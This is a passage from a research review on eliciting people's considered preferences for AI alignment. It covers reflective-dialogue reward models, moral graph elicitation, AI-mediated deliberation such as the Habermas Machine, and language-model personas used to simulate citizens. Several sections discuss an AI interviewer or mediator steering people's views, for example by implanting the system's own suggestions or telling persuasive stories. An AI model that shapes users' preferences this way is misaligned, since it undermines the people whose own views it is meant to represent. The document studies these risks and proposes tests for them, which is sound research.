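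A platform that cares most about whether people are still satisfied in six months cannot wait that long to train on every recommendation, so it needs an early signal that predicts later satisfaction. The timing of return visits, which the Meta researchers used, is one candidate. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) suggests another, based on two surveys with more than 8,000 valid responses in total. People sometimes hesitate over a recommendation and then put up with it although they don't want it, which a click-based system would count as a success. The hypothesis is that such tolerance is worse for them than rejecting the item at once, and that if it happens repeatedly they will trust the system less and eventually leave.

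Finding out whether hesitation predicts departure would require following people over time, not just surveying them about their habits. Even a signal that predicts well can stop predicting well once a platform optimizes for it. If a platform started the next video automatically, viewers would have no chance to hesitate but might be no happier. The platform would need to keep checking the early signal against what people say months later. Research offers little guidance on how many months to wait. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* reports finding almost no published work on how users' experience of recommenders changes over time, or on how long a change to a system takes to have its effect.

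## Eliciting considered preferences through dialogue

An interviewer can help people think through their answers more than a survey does, by asking for reasons and raising things they have overlooked. Few people have access to a trained interviewer, but a language model can interview anyone who has fifteen minutes, then use the transcript to predict how that person would judge new cases. The risk is that an interviewer may give people a preference while helping them work out their own.

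### Explaining respect to a machine

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) present Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system they built for such conversations. They believe people often construct their preferences when they face an unfamiliar case, so the system alternates between asking for verdicts and asking about the reasons behind them.

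In the first test, a blue agent moves around a small grid containing apples and garbage. The grid has four orchards, one belonging to the blue agent and the others to three gray agents. The blue agent earns a reward for picking apples but not for collecting garbage. The user wants the agent to behave respectfully and has to explain what that means.

The first loop, "preference construction", starts by sorting a pool of recorded runs into k groups with k-means clustering, a standard method that makes the runs in each group as close as possible to the group's average. The system then shows the user the most typical run from each group, so that a few examples cover very different kinds of behavior. The user says whether each run is respectful and why.

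A language model reads these explanations alongside a text version of each run. It guesses which features the user is relying on and proposes others. Suppose Ana has objected every time the blue agent left its own orchard. The system might reply that she seems to care about agents staying in their own orchards, and ask whether it also matters to her if the agent picks up garbage. Ana confirms or corrects the guess and answers the question. If her idea of respect has changed, she can explain the first runs again.

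Once she is satisfied with her definition, the "uncertainty reduction" loop begins. The language model now judges runs from a second pool, using the whole conversation as its guide. For each run it gives a probability p(1) to the label "respectful" and p(0) to the label "disrespectful". Its uncertainty is

U = 1 - |p(1) - p(0)|

Suppose in one run the blue agent stays at home and picks its own apples, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then U = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2. In another run it enters a neighbor's orchard, but only to clear garbage, and the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. Then U = 1 - 0.1 = 0.9, so the system asks Ana about this run. Her explanation becomes part of the conversation, and the model judges the pool again. The loop ends when the highest remaining U falls below a chosen threshold.

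Blair and colleagues call the result a verbal reward model. Ordinary RLHF fits numerical scores to many comparisons, but here the language model rereads what Ana said and gives a new run a reward of 1 if p(1) is higher than p(0), and 0 otherwise. A run with p(1) = 0.55 therefore gets the same reward as one with p(1) = 0.99. U measures the model's uncertainty rather than Ana's, so the method will not query her about a run that the model is confidently wrong about.

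### What the dialogue added

Blair and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 21 people taught the system what they meant by respect. In the second, 9 people worked through dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash and must either stay on course or swerve, with different people or animals harmed in each case. After the dialogue, each participant labeled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these to test the predictions and the other 30 to train conventional neural networks for comparison. They also tested a verbal reward model that was given the participant's explanations of example cases but not the reflective exchange.

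| | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Self-driving car (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on respectful runs and accuracy on disrespectful ones, so guessing scores 50%. The reflective exchange added 9 percentage points in the first study, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13, and 12 points in the second, with an interval of 4 to 27. The second result comes from only nine people, and its interval includes both a small improvement and a very large one.

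The first study makes a good case for learning about people one at a time. Participants used twelve different features to judge respect. One of them cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, although it had 630 of them. In the car study people agreed more, and pooling their labels worked well. (How to combine individual models fairly when people disagree is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

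The dialogue needed very few examples, four in the first study and six in the second, but it took about 18 minutes on average in the car study. Participants then labeled all 50 scenarios in about 12 minutes, so 30 labels took them roughly seven. A small network trained on those 30 labels predicted their other answers much better than the verbal model did. Giving the network each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers helped, since a network that worked from pictures scored only 67%. Participants may also have labeled faster and more consistently because they had just discussed the subject. Still, if a designer already knows which features matter, giving 30 quick labels may be a better use of someone's time than a conversation. Dialogue seems more promising for topics like respect, where nobody could have listed the features in advance.

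The exact figures deserve little weight for several reasons. All 30 participants came from one university, and none was older than 39. The system ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. To save time, the researchers allowed only one pass through each loop. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second revised their first explanations.

The comparison itself is a bigger problem. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same two studies, explains that every participant used the full system, so no group went without the reflective exchange. The researchers built the comparison model from what the same participants had said before that exchange, and tested both models on labels they gave afterward.

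Suppose Ana begins by thinking that respect means staying in one's own orchard, and the system's question convinces her that garbage matters too. The comparison model uses only her first view, so it will mispredict her later labels even if it captured that view perfectly. The 9-point gain could mean that the dialogue drew out more of what people already thought, or that it changed what they thought and only one of the two models had information about the change. Both probably happened. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to narrow, extend or rethink their definitions, while at least one said the suggestions had made no difference.

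### Asking which value is wiser

Even if the dialogue did change people's minds, a label cannot show whether the change was for the better. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) put this question to people directly. Their method, moral graph elicitation, is to collect values from many people and ask which values are wiser than others.

Each participant first picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asks what an AI should take into account when it answers. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule, so the chatbot asks about a real choice they have made, or about somebody they admire, and what that person paid attention to when choosing. It summarizes the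 answers on a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to.

The card leaves out merely practical considerations. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, the card would omit whether the place is open but include whether it allows an intimate conversation, because that reflects what she cherishes.

Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of "wiser", a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B there. This may be because A makes clear what was important about B, or because it balances B against something else that matters. For example, a father who values obedience might come to think that he really wanted his son to take responsibility for his own work. He could then stop thinking about obedience when homework comes up, though he may still need it when his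 son is about to run into the road.

To collect these judgments, GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the moral graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that context only. The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value ranks higher if people consider it wiser than other high-ranking values.

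The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. Nearly all (97%) arrived at a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, although the questions had been chosen to divide people. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

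The ranking also gave some weight to experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgments came in, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is an encouraging sign that a group can recognize expertise without anyone appointing experts, but the evidence covers only one value, which came up in only 22% of those conversations.

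Unlike Ana's verbal reward model, a moral graph contains explicit claims about which changes of mind are improvements. Anyone can inspect these claims and trace them back to the people who made them. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage over Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which leaves the AI to work out what wiser people would want. But the arrows record what most participants thought about a character in a story, which is only indirect evidence about Ana. She might consider the same change and reject it. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the graph for later work, so the trial doesn't show whether people would like such a model's advice.

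The stories are the weakest part of the method because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been approving of the storytelling rather than of the change itself. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to write every story in both directions and show each version to different readers. If 70% of one group think the father grew wiser by moving from obedience to responsibility, and 65% of the other group think he grew wiser by doing the reverse, the arrow mostly reflects how GPT-4 told the story.

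### Arguing over a decision

In both of these systems, the model asks questions and makes suggestions but takes no position. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, participants had to predict whether an American university would admit an applicant to a graduate program, and they could argue about it with an AI that had made its own prediction.

The participant first states how much each part of the application raises or lowers the chance of admission. The AI then shows its own weights, which come from a statistical model trained on earlier decisions. Suppose Ana thinks the applicant's grades lower the chance by 5 percentage points, while the AI's weight for them is plus 13. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, leads a discussion of the parts where they differ. Ana might point out that the applicant studied engineering, where high grades are hard to get.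 The language model rates the strength of her argument on nine criteria, including relevance, logic and evidence, and the AI may change its weight in response. Ana can change hers at any time.

Ma and colleagues chose difficult applications, on which both people and the statistical model were right only about half the time. In this exploratory test, people made more accurate predictions with the deliberating AI than with a conventional assistant that gave a recommendation and explained it. They were also better at following the AI's advice when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong.

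This supports the idea that discussion can improve people's judgment, but like the Fermi and Politifact tasks, it concerns questions with a recorded answer, which preferences lack. (The applicants were synthetic, so the answers were too.)

Another merit of the design would carry over to preferences. Participants commit to their own weights before they see the AI's, so the researchers have a record of what each person thought about each item beforehand. If Ana had written down what she meant by respect before the system mentioned garbage, it would be easy to see what she had taken from the system.

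### Asking again

Without an answer key, the obvious way to check whether a preference is considered is to ask for it again later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by features such as the years of life the patient would gain and the time spent waiting. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognize them.

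In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyze. On three easy questions they made their usual choice about 99% of the time. On three that divided the participants, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time, and just 5 of the 52 never wavered on any of the six. In the smaller study, with 19 people, only one question proved really divisive, and the figure for it was 90%. (The paper's abstract puts the rate of changed answers on controversial questions a little higher, at around 10-18%.)

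These figures make people sound more consistent than they are. Someone who makes her usual choice 86% of the time, with independent lapses, will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often pairs of models agreed across every possible patient profile. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of cases, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Models of a simulated participant who followed fixed rules agreed on 89%, so imperfect fitting explains only part of the disagreement.

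People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one of the divisive questions), so haste does not seem to be the cause. They wavered most when their other answers implied that they rated the two patients almost equally.

This is awkward for systems like the one Ana used, because the uncertainty loop selects borderline cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but are also the ones where she is least likely to give the same answer twice. If Ana was torn about the agent that trespassed to collect garbage, her one answer will still guide every later judgment. The system could ask her twice, or let her say that she has no preference. Wavering between two equally good options is not a mistake, so recording a tie is more accurate than recording whichever answer she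 happened to give.

When people do change their answers, it is hard to tell whether they have learned something. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Some gradually based their choices on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they had grown tired and started taking shortcuts. Others kept shifting the weight they gave to each feature, with no obvious direction. Models that predicted people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and their predictions generally got worse over time.

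When a person's choices change, a developer should follow the change if it reflects learning and ignore it if it reflects fatigue. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish the two from choices alone, even weeks of them, and need to collect people's reasons as well. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result supports the same conclusion on theoretical grounds.

Agreement on retest is useful but ambiguous evidence, because a person who repeats a slogan will give the same answer each time, while a person who has just understood something will change theirs. It would be more informative to compare people who have been through a reflective dialogue with people who spent the same time on something else, and see which group's answers change less over the following month.

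The same follow-up could test whether people endorse the result. A month later, Ana could look at a sample of her reward model's outputs and say which she endorses and why. Blair and colleagues collected their labels right after the dialogue, when the system's suggestions were still fresh in people's minds.

A considered preference should also stay the same when the question is reworded. Boerstler and colleagues changed only the order of the information, so their figures may be too optimistic. The gamblers in Las Vegas reversed their preferences when they were asked to price bets instead of choosing between them. A comparable test for kidneys would tell some people that there is "a 20% chance that the body rejects the organ" and others that there is "an 80% chance that it does not". If a reflective dialogue works, it should shrink the difference between the two groups' answers.

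### When the model's suggestion becomes the user's reason

Someone who had simply adopted the model's view could pass all of these tests. A month later, Ana might say that respectful agents pick up garbage, however she was asked, only because the system once mentioned garbage.

That isn't necessarily bad. A friend who mentions something Ana has overlooked helps her think, and a reason can be her own even if someone else suggested it. It becomes a problem if she would have accepted whatever the system happened to mention.

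To settle this, a trial would have to vary the suggestions while keeping everything else the same. Comparing dialogue with no dialogue would not be enough, because any dialogue also gives people time to think. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred people to four groups and show them all the same runs. The system would ask the first group whether garbage matters, the second whether it matters if the agent crowds its neighbors, and the third about something irrelevant, such as whether the agent's first step is to the left. It would ask the fourth group only an open question about whether anything else is important. Everyone would label the same scenarios before the dialogue, straight after it and a month later.

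If garbage affects the labels of 60% of the first group and 25% of the fourth, the suggestion accounts for the 35-point difference. If many people in the third group start to care about the agent's first step, people are deferring to the system, and deference probably explains a good deal of the 35-point difference too. If hardly any do, the people who started to care about garbage were presumably judging the suggestion on its merits.

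The researchers could then give the first two groups each other's suggestion. If the groups end up with similar definitions after hearing both, the order made no difference. If each group sticks to what it heard first, the system's opening question has largely determined what respect means to them. Railton's method of arriving at an ideal adviser also requires that the order not matter, and researchers can easily use a chatbot to test whether it does on hundreds of people.

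As a simple precaution, designers can have the system ask open questions before it offers suggestions. If Ana has already written down her own reasons, she can compare them with the system's, and so can anyone who later wants to know where her definition of respect came from.

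## Mediating and simulating group deliberation with AI

When Ana thinks a question through with a chatbot, she considers only her own reasons and those in the chatbot's replies. In a group she would also hear from people with other jobs, incomes and politics, who may know things she doesn't. Political scientists have organized such discussions for decades and measured how they change people's opinions. More recently, AI researchers have built systems that mediate between participants, and others that replace the participants with language models playing citizens.

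### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method to estimate, from the second survey, what the public would think about an issue if it had a good opportunity to consider it. An ordinary poll can't show this, because someone whose opinion is one among millions has little reason to study tax policy. Participants in a deliberative poll have more reason to, because each opinion counts for more in a sample of a few hundred.

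*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019. First, 526 registered voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants then received briefing materials, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Over a long weekend they alternated between moderated discussions in groups of about 13 and sessions where they questioned panels of experts. Before leaving, they rated the proposals again. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions twice without the briefing or discussions.

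Citizens' juries and assemblies usually try to agree on a recommendation, but deliberative polls do not. Participants in a deliberative poll fill in the final questionnaire in confidence, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

At the start, 26 of the 47 proposals divided the parties extremely, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the rating scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most members of each party who took a position leaned towards their party's end. Stanford News (2021) reported that the parties moved closer on 22 of these 26 proposals, significantly so on 19, while the control group changed little. Participants also felt much less hostile towards the other party afterwards.

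The control group makes it unlikely that these changes came from the news or from answering the same survey twice. The briefing alone probably did not cause them either. According to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts separately found little or no change among people who only received information.

It is harder to show that the changes were improvements. People who have spent a weekend together may soften their views out of courtesy as well as because of the arguments. The changes may also have faded. A teaching page from PolicyEd (2022) asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views", but gives no figures. If they did go back, their weekend opinions would be a poor guide to what they will support a year later. Those opinions could still have been well considered, since people may revert because they forget the arguments and go home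 to friends who share their politics.

Flying hundreds of people to one city is also expensive. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses Fishkin's trilemma between including as many people as possible, giving everyone equal influence, and having people think carefully. A national election can achieve the first two and a deliberative poll the last two. Tessler and colleagues hope AI mediators will make it easier to achieve all three.

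### One round with the Habermas Machine

They place most of their hope in the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants write to the system privately and never speak to one another. Parties to a dispute may meet a human mediator separately in much the same way.

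Suppose Ana and four other people are discussing whether the United Kingdom should lower its voting age to 16, one of the questions in the study. A round takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person has five minutes to write a short paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, the reasons for it.
2. A large language model reads the five paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller preference model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that person wrote.
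4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

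Steps 3 and 4 are a simulated election, and the experiments suggest that this part of the system contributed most to people's endorsement. To train the preference model, the researchers collected rankings from earlier participants, split the rankings into pairwise comparisons and applied the Bradley-Terry formula. A simplified case with three candidates shows how the election works.

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
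|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Lower the age to 16 | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| Ana | Try it in local elections | Lower the age to 16 | Keep it at 18 |
| Two people | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age to 16 |

The local trial beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins, although only Ana puts it first. Now suppose the preference model wrongly predicts from Ana's paragraph that she would put lowering the age first. That statement would then beat both of the others by three to two, and the group might never see the compromise. Although participants can reject the winner in step 5, they can't choose a statement that the simulated election has eliminated.

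### Comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through an online platform. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn bonuses of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred.

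Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human ones, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at expressing the majority's view. The raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

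This is a fairly small advantage over motivated amateurs, and the study did not test professional mediators. The machine's speed matters more. It produced a statement within seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes to write one from only five opinions.

The critiques also helped. Across three groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the system wrote some of the later statements without using the critiques. Participants still ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

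### Agreement and minorities

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 80 - 20 = 60 points, and a group that splits three to two scores 20. After deliberation with the machine, scores rose by about eight points on average. If everyone takes a side, one person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so an average rise of eight amounts to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

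Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not rise, which suggests that mediation did more than expose people to other views. But these participants also skipped the critiques, which could explain some of the difference. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so mediation may have caused the convergence whether the mediator was a human or an AI.

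The researchers also measured how much influence minorities had on the statements. They used a program that turns text into a list of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and then estimated the weight of the minority's opinions in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the system took into account the minority's objections to the first statement.

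The machine gave minorities more than their share of influence over the wording, but participants' own opinions moved somewhat towards the majority overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The measure of wording is rough, because a text's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed.

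Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not significantly more likely to move to that side. This is some evidence that the general slant of the machine's statements did not steer people, but it can't rule out that the statements presented one side's case more skillfully.

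### Common ground without new information

The Habermas Machine looks for common ground, which Tessler and colleagues define as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. Ana might endorse the local trial as a fair place to start, or because she thinks the process was fair, and still hope that the voting age stays the same.

In about two thirds of discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own first paragraph. Yet in 60% of discussions, they also said their view had not changed. One plausible explanation is that the machine often put into words what people already thought. That would make it useful for eliciting preferences, but people may still not have thought carefully about the opinions it expressed.

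The machine also doesn't give people new facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes ways to judge how democratic an AI system is, notes that the Habermas Machine assumes its participants are already informed. The virtual assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. If all five people in Ana's group believe the same false statistic about young voters, the machine may repeat it in a statement that all five endorse. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce ill-informed statements. The preference model has a related limitation. It learned from rankings people gave within minutes of reading the statements, so it predicts elicited preferences, and nobody has shown that these match what the same people would want after a weekend like the one in Dallas.

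The two methods could complement each other. A deliberative poll gives participants information and a chance to discuss it, but doesn't produce a joint text. The Habermas Machine does produce one, but gives participants no information. An organizer could brief people first, let them draft statements with the machine, and then ask for their opinions in a confidential questionnaire. The questionnaire would show whether people privately hold the position they have just endorsed as a group.

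### Objections to machine mediation

Some critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own view of deliberation, since on Volpe's reading Habermas did not hold that deliberation should aim at consensus. A defender can reply that a group statement may record a disagreement, for example that the group agrees on the goal but not on the cost. This is a good reply for a group of five. But the system chooses statements by their predicted endorsement, so it will record a disagreement only when people are likely to endorse that wording.

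The problem could get worse in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues warn that maximizing endorsement among a thousand people might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether they reflected opinions people had expressed. They suggest dividing the thousand into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results in two more stages. People could inspect the statements at each stage. But a view held by one person at every table might disappear at the first stage, even though a hundred people shared it.

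*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes two political criticisms. Palomo Hernández argues that the optimization target, the training data and the voting rule all build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that relying on technical solutions can take the politics out of political questions. The first criticism is clearly right, since a designer can give a minority more or less influence by changing the voting rule. This is a reason to tell participants about these choices and let them contest them. The same criticism applies to the rules of human assemblies.

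Others worry about what people lose when they deliberate without meeting. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy. America in One Room provides some support for this worry, because its participants spent days in the same small groups and left feeling much less hostile towards the other party.

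Tessler and colleagues name two further dangers. The preference model may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English, which would give them less influence over the result. People might also exaggerate their opinions once they learn how the system responds. Showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes would help with the first problem, but it might make the second worse by showing people what exaggerating achieves.

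Other AI tools support discussion without writing a common statement. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages in divisive political chats. The partners of people who used it found the conversation better, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. Tessler and colleagues also cite early evidence that a tool similar to theirs can improve the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. On Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls, participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as discussions with a human one on several measures. Automated moderation may be the easiest use to defend, because the participants still exchange the arguments themselves.

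### Personas as survey respondents

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on human attention as the remaining bottleneck and proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives. Another approach would take even less of people's time by leaving them out altogether. A researcher prompts a language model to play hundreds of different people, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Busan, and has these persona agents discuss a policy. If this worked, a government could preview a public debate in an afternoon.

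*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested two conditions that such a preview would have to meet. The agents' opinions should match those of the population they represent, and any changes in those opinions should come from what the agents tell one another. The team, based mainly at the Korean university KAIST, used 640 detailed profiles of fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Six language models answered eight policy questions as each fictional person, and the researchers compared the answers with two national surveys.

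These are the percentages that chose the first of two options, for the study's main model, GPT-6-sol.

| Question | Survey of people | Personas | Model without a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68 | 90 | 100 |
| Stronger penalties for polluters | 54 | 43 | 18 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70 | 97 | 1 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 100 |
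| Flexible work before higher leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| Childcare support before better curricula | 58 | 79 | 100 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56 | 11 | 0 |
| Easier housing loans before reserved homes | 53 | 98 | 49 |

The personas missed the survey results by 31 percentage points on average, and the six models' average errors ranged from 23 to 31 points. Guessing 50% for every question would have missed by only about nine points. That guess was a little more accurate because the public was fairly evenly divided on most of these questions, but a simulated public should at least reproduce an even division.

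The profiles did affect the answers. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol missed by 41 points, and adding age, sex, education and region reduced this to 30. Adding a full life story did not reduce it further. The personas also failed to reproduce differences between groups. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the simulated difference was in the same direction as the real one 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times, with ten ties.

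The personas were also too similar to one another. On the original questionnaires, which have more options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two personas matched on the same traits did so 46% to 47% of the time. For deliberation, this may be a worse fault than getting the average wrong, because people in a discussion learn most from those who are demographically similar to them but have different reasons.

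### Debating without hearing anyone

Next, Jang and colleagues put the agents into groups of six, with three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. After each round, every agent answered the original question again in private. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed position, and on six of the seven questions they could test this way, the even split turned into a clear majority. The transcripts looked like good deliberation. Agents gave reasons, treated one another with respect, and responded to earlier points more often as the debate went on.

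The agents may not have persuaded one another. The researchers repeated the debates as sealed monologues, in which each agent still made three speeches and answered the same private question but saw only its own earlier speeches. In five of the six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place on average as they had after debating. On the housing question, for example, an average of 5.70 of six GPT-6-sol agents favored the first option after a debate and 5.55 after the monologues.

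This control matters because two different processes can produce the same transcript. An agent may change its answer because another agent made a good point, or because the model tends to give a different answer after writing a few paragraphs about the topic. Comparing answers before and after the debate cannot distinguish these processes. Reading the debate cannot either, because an agent may credit another agent's argument for a change that would have happened anyway. If the answer still changes when the other agents are removed, they were not necessary for the change.

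The agents did have some effect on one another. When the researchers compared individual groups, debates differed from monologues by about a third of an agent more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. Most of this effect came from the question about penalties for polluters, the only one that divided the GPT-6-sol personas fairly evenly in the first survey. Interaction may therefore matter more where a model has no strong tendency of its own, but a user who wants to forecast a debate can't assume that interaction between the agents affected the result.

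Telling each agent which side it had chosen earlier, in one line of the prompt for its first speech, had a much larger effect. The share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed position fell from 48% to zero, and in the other five models it fell to between 1% and 15%. A researcher could therefore make the same simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by adding or removing that line. Groups in which nobody changed position scored as well as the others on nearly every measure of discussion quality.

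### The Shin-Kori comparison

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys before receiving any information, after studying the issue, and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues used records from the first survey to build 498 agents for each model. Each agent's profile gave a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

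The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
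| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel finished with a clear majority for resuming construction, but all six models' simulated discussions ended with a majority for halting it. The closest model missed the panel's result by ten points, while predicting that nobody would change sides after the first survey would have missed by about two.

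Deliberation hardly altered the balance between the sides in the real panel, but it helped many members reach an opinion. The share who were undecided fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% by the end.

All the models could state the outcome of the real poll when the researchers asked them directly, but recall of that outcome did not explain the errors. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

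Another test varied the stated source of an argument. Each agent read a statement opposing its current position. When no source was given, 75% of GPT-6-sol agents changed their answers. The share fell to 34% when the statement was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant, but rose to 93% when it was attributed to the agent's own last turn. This pattern would make agents poor substitutes for people in a deliberation, where participants are supposed to learn mainly from one another.

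The simulated discussion was much shorter than the real session and had no experts or moderators, and the agents knew only five facts about the people they represented. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. Longer discussions, richer profiles or extended reasoning might give better results. But the short discussion can't explain why five of the six models were significantly wrong about the panel's opinions before it began.

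### Self-sycophancy

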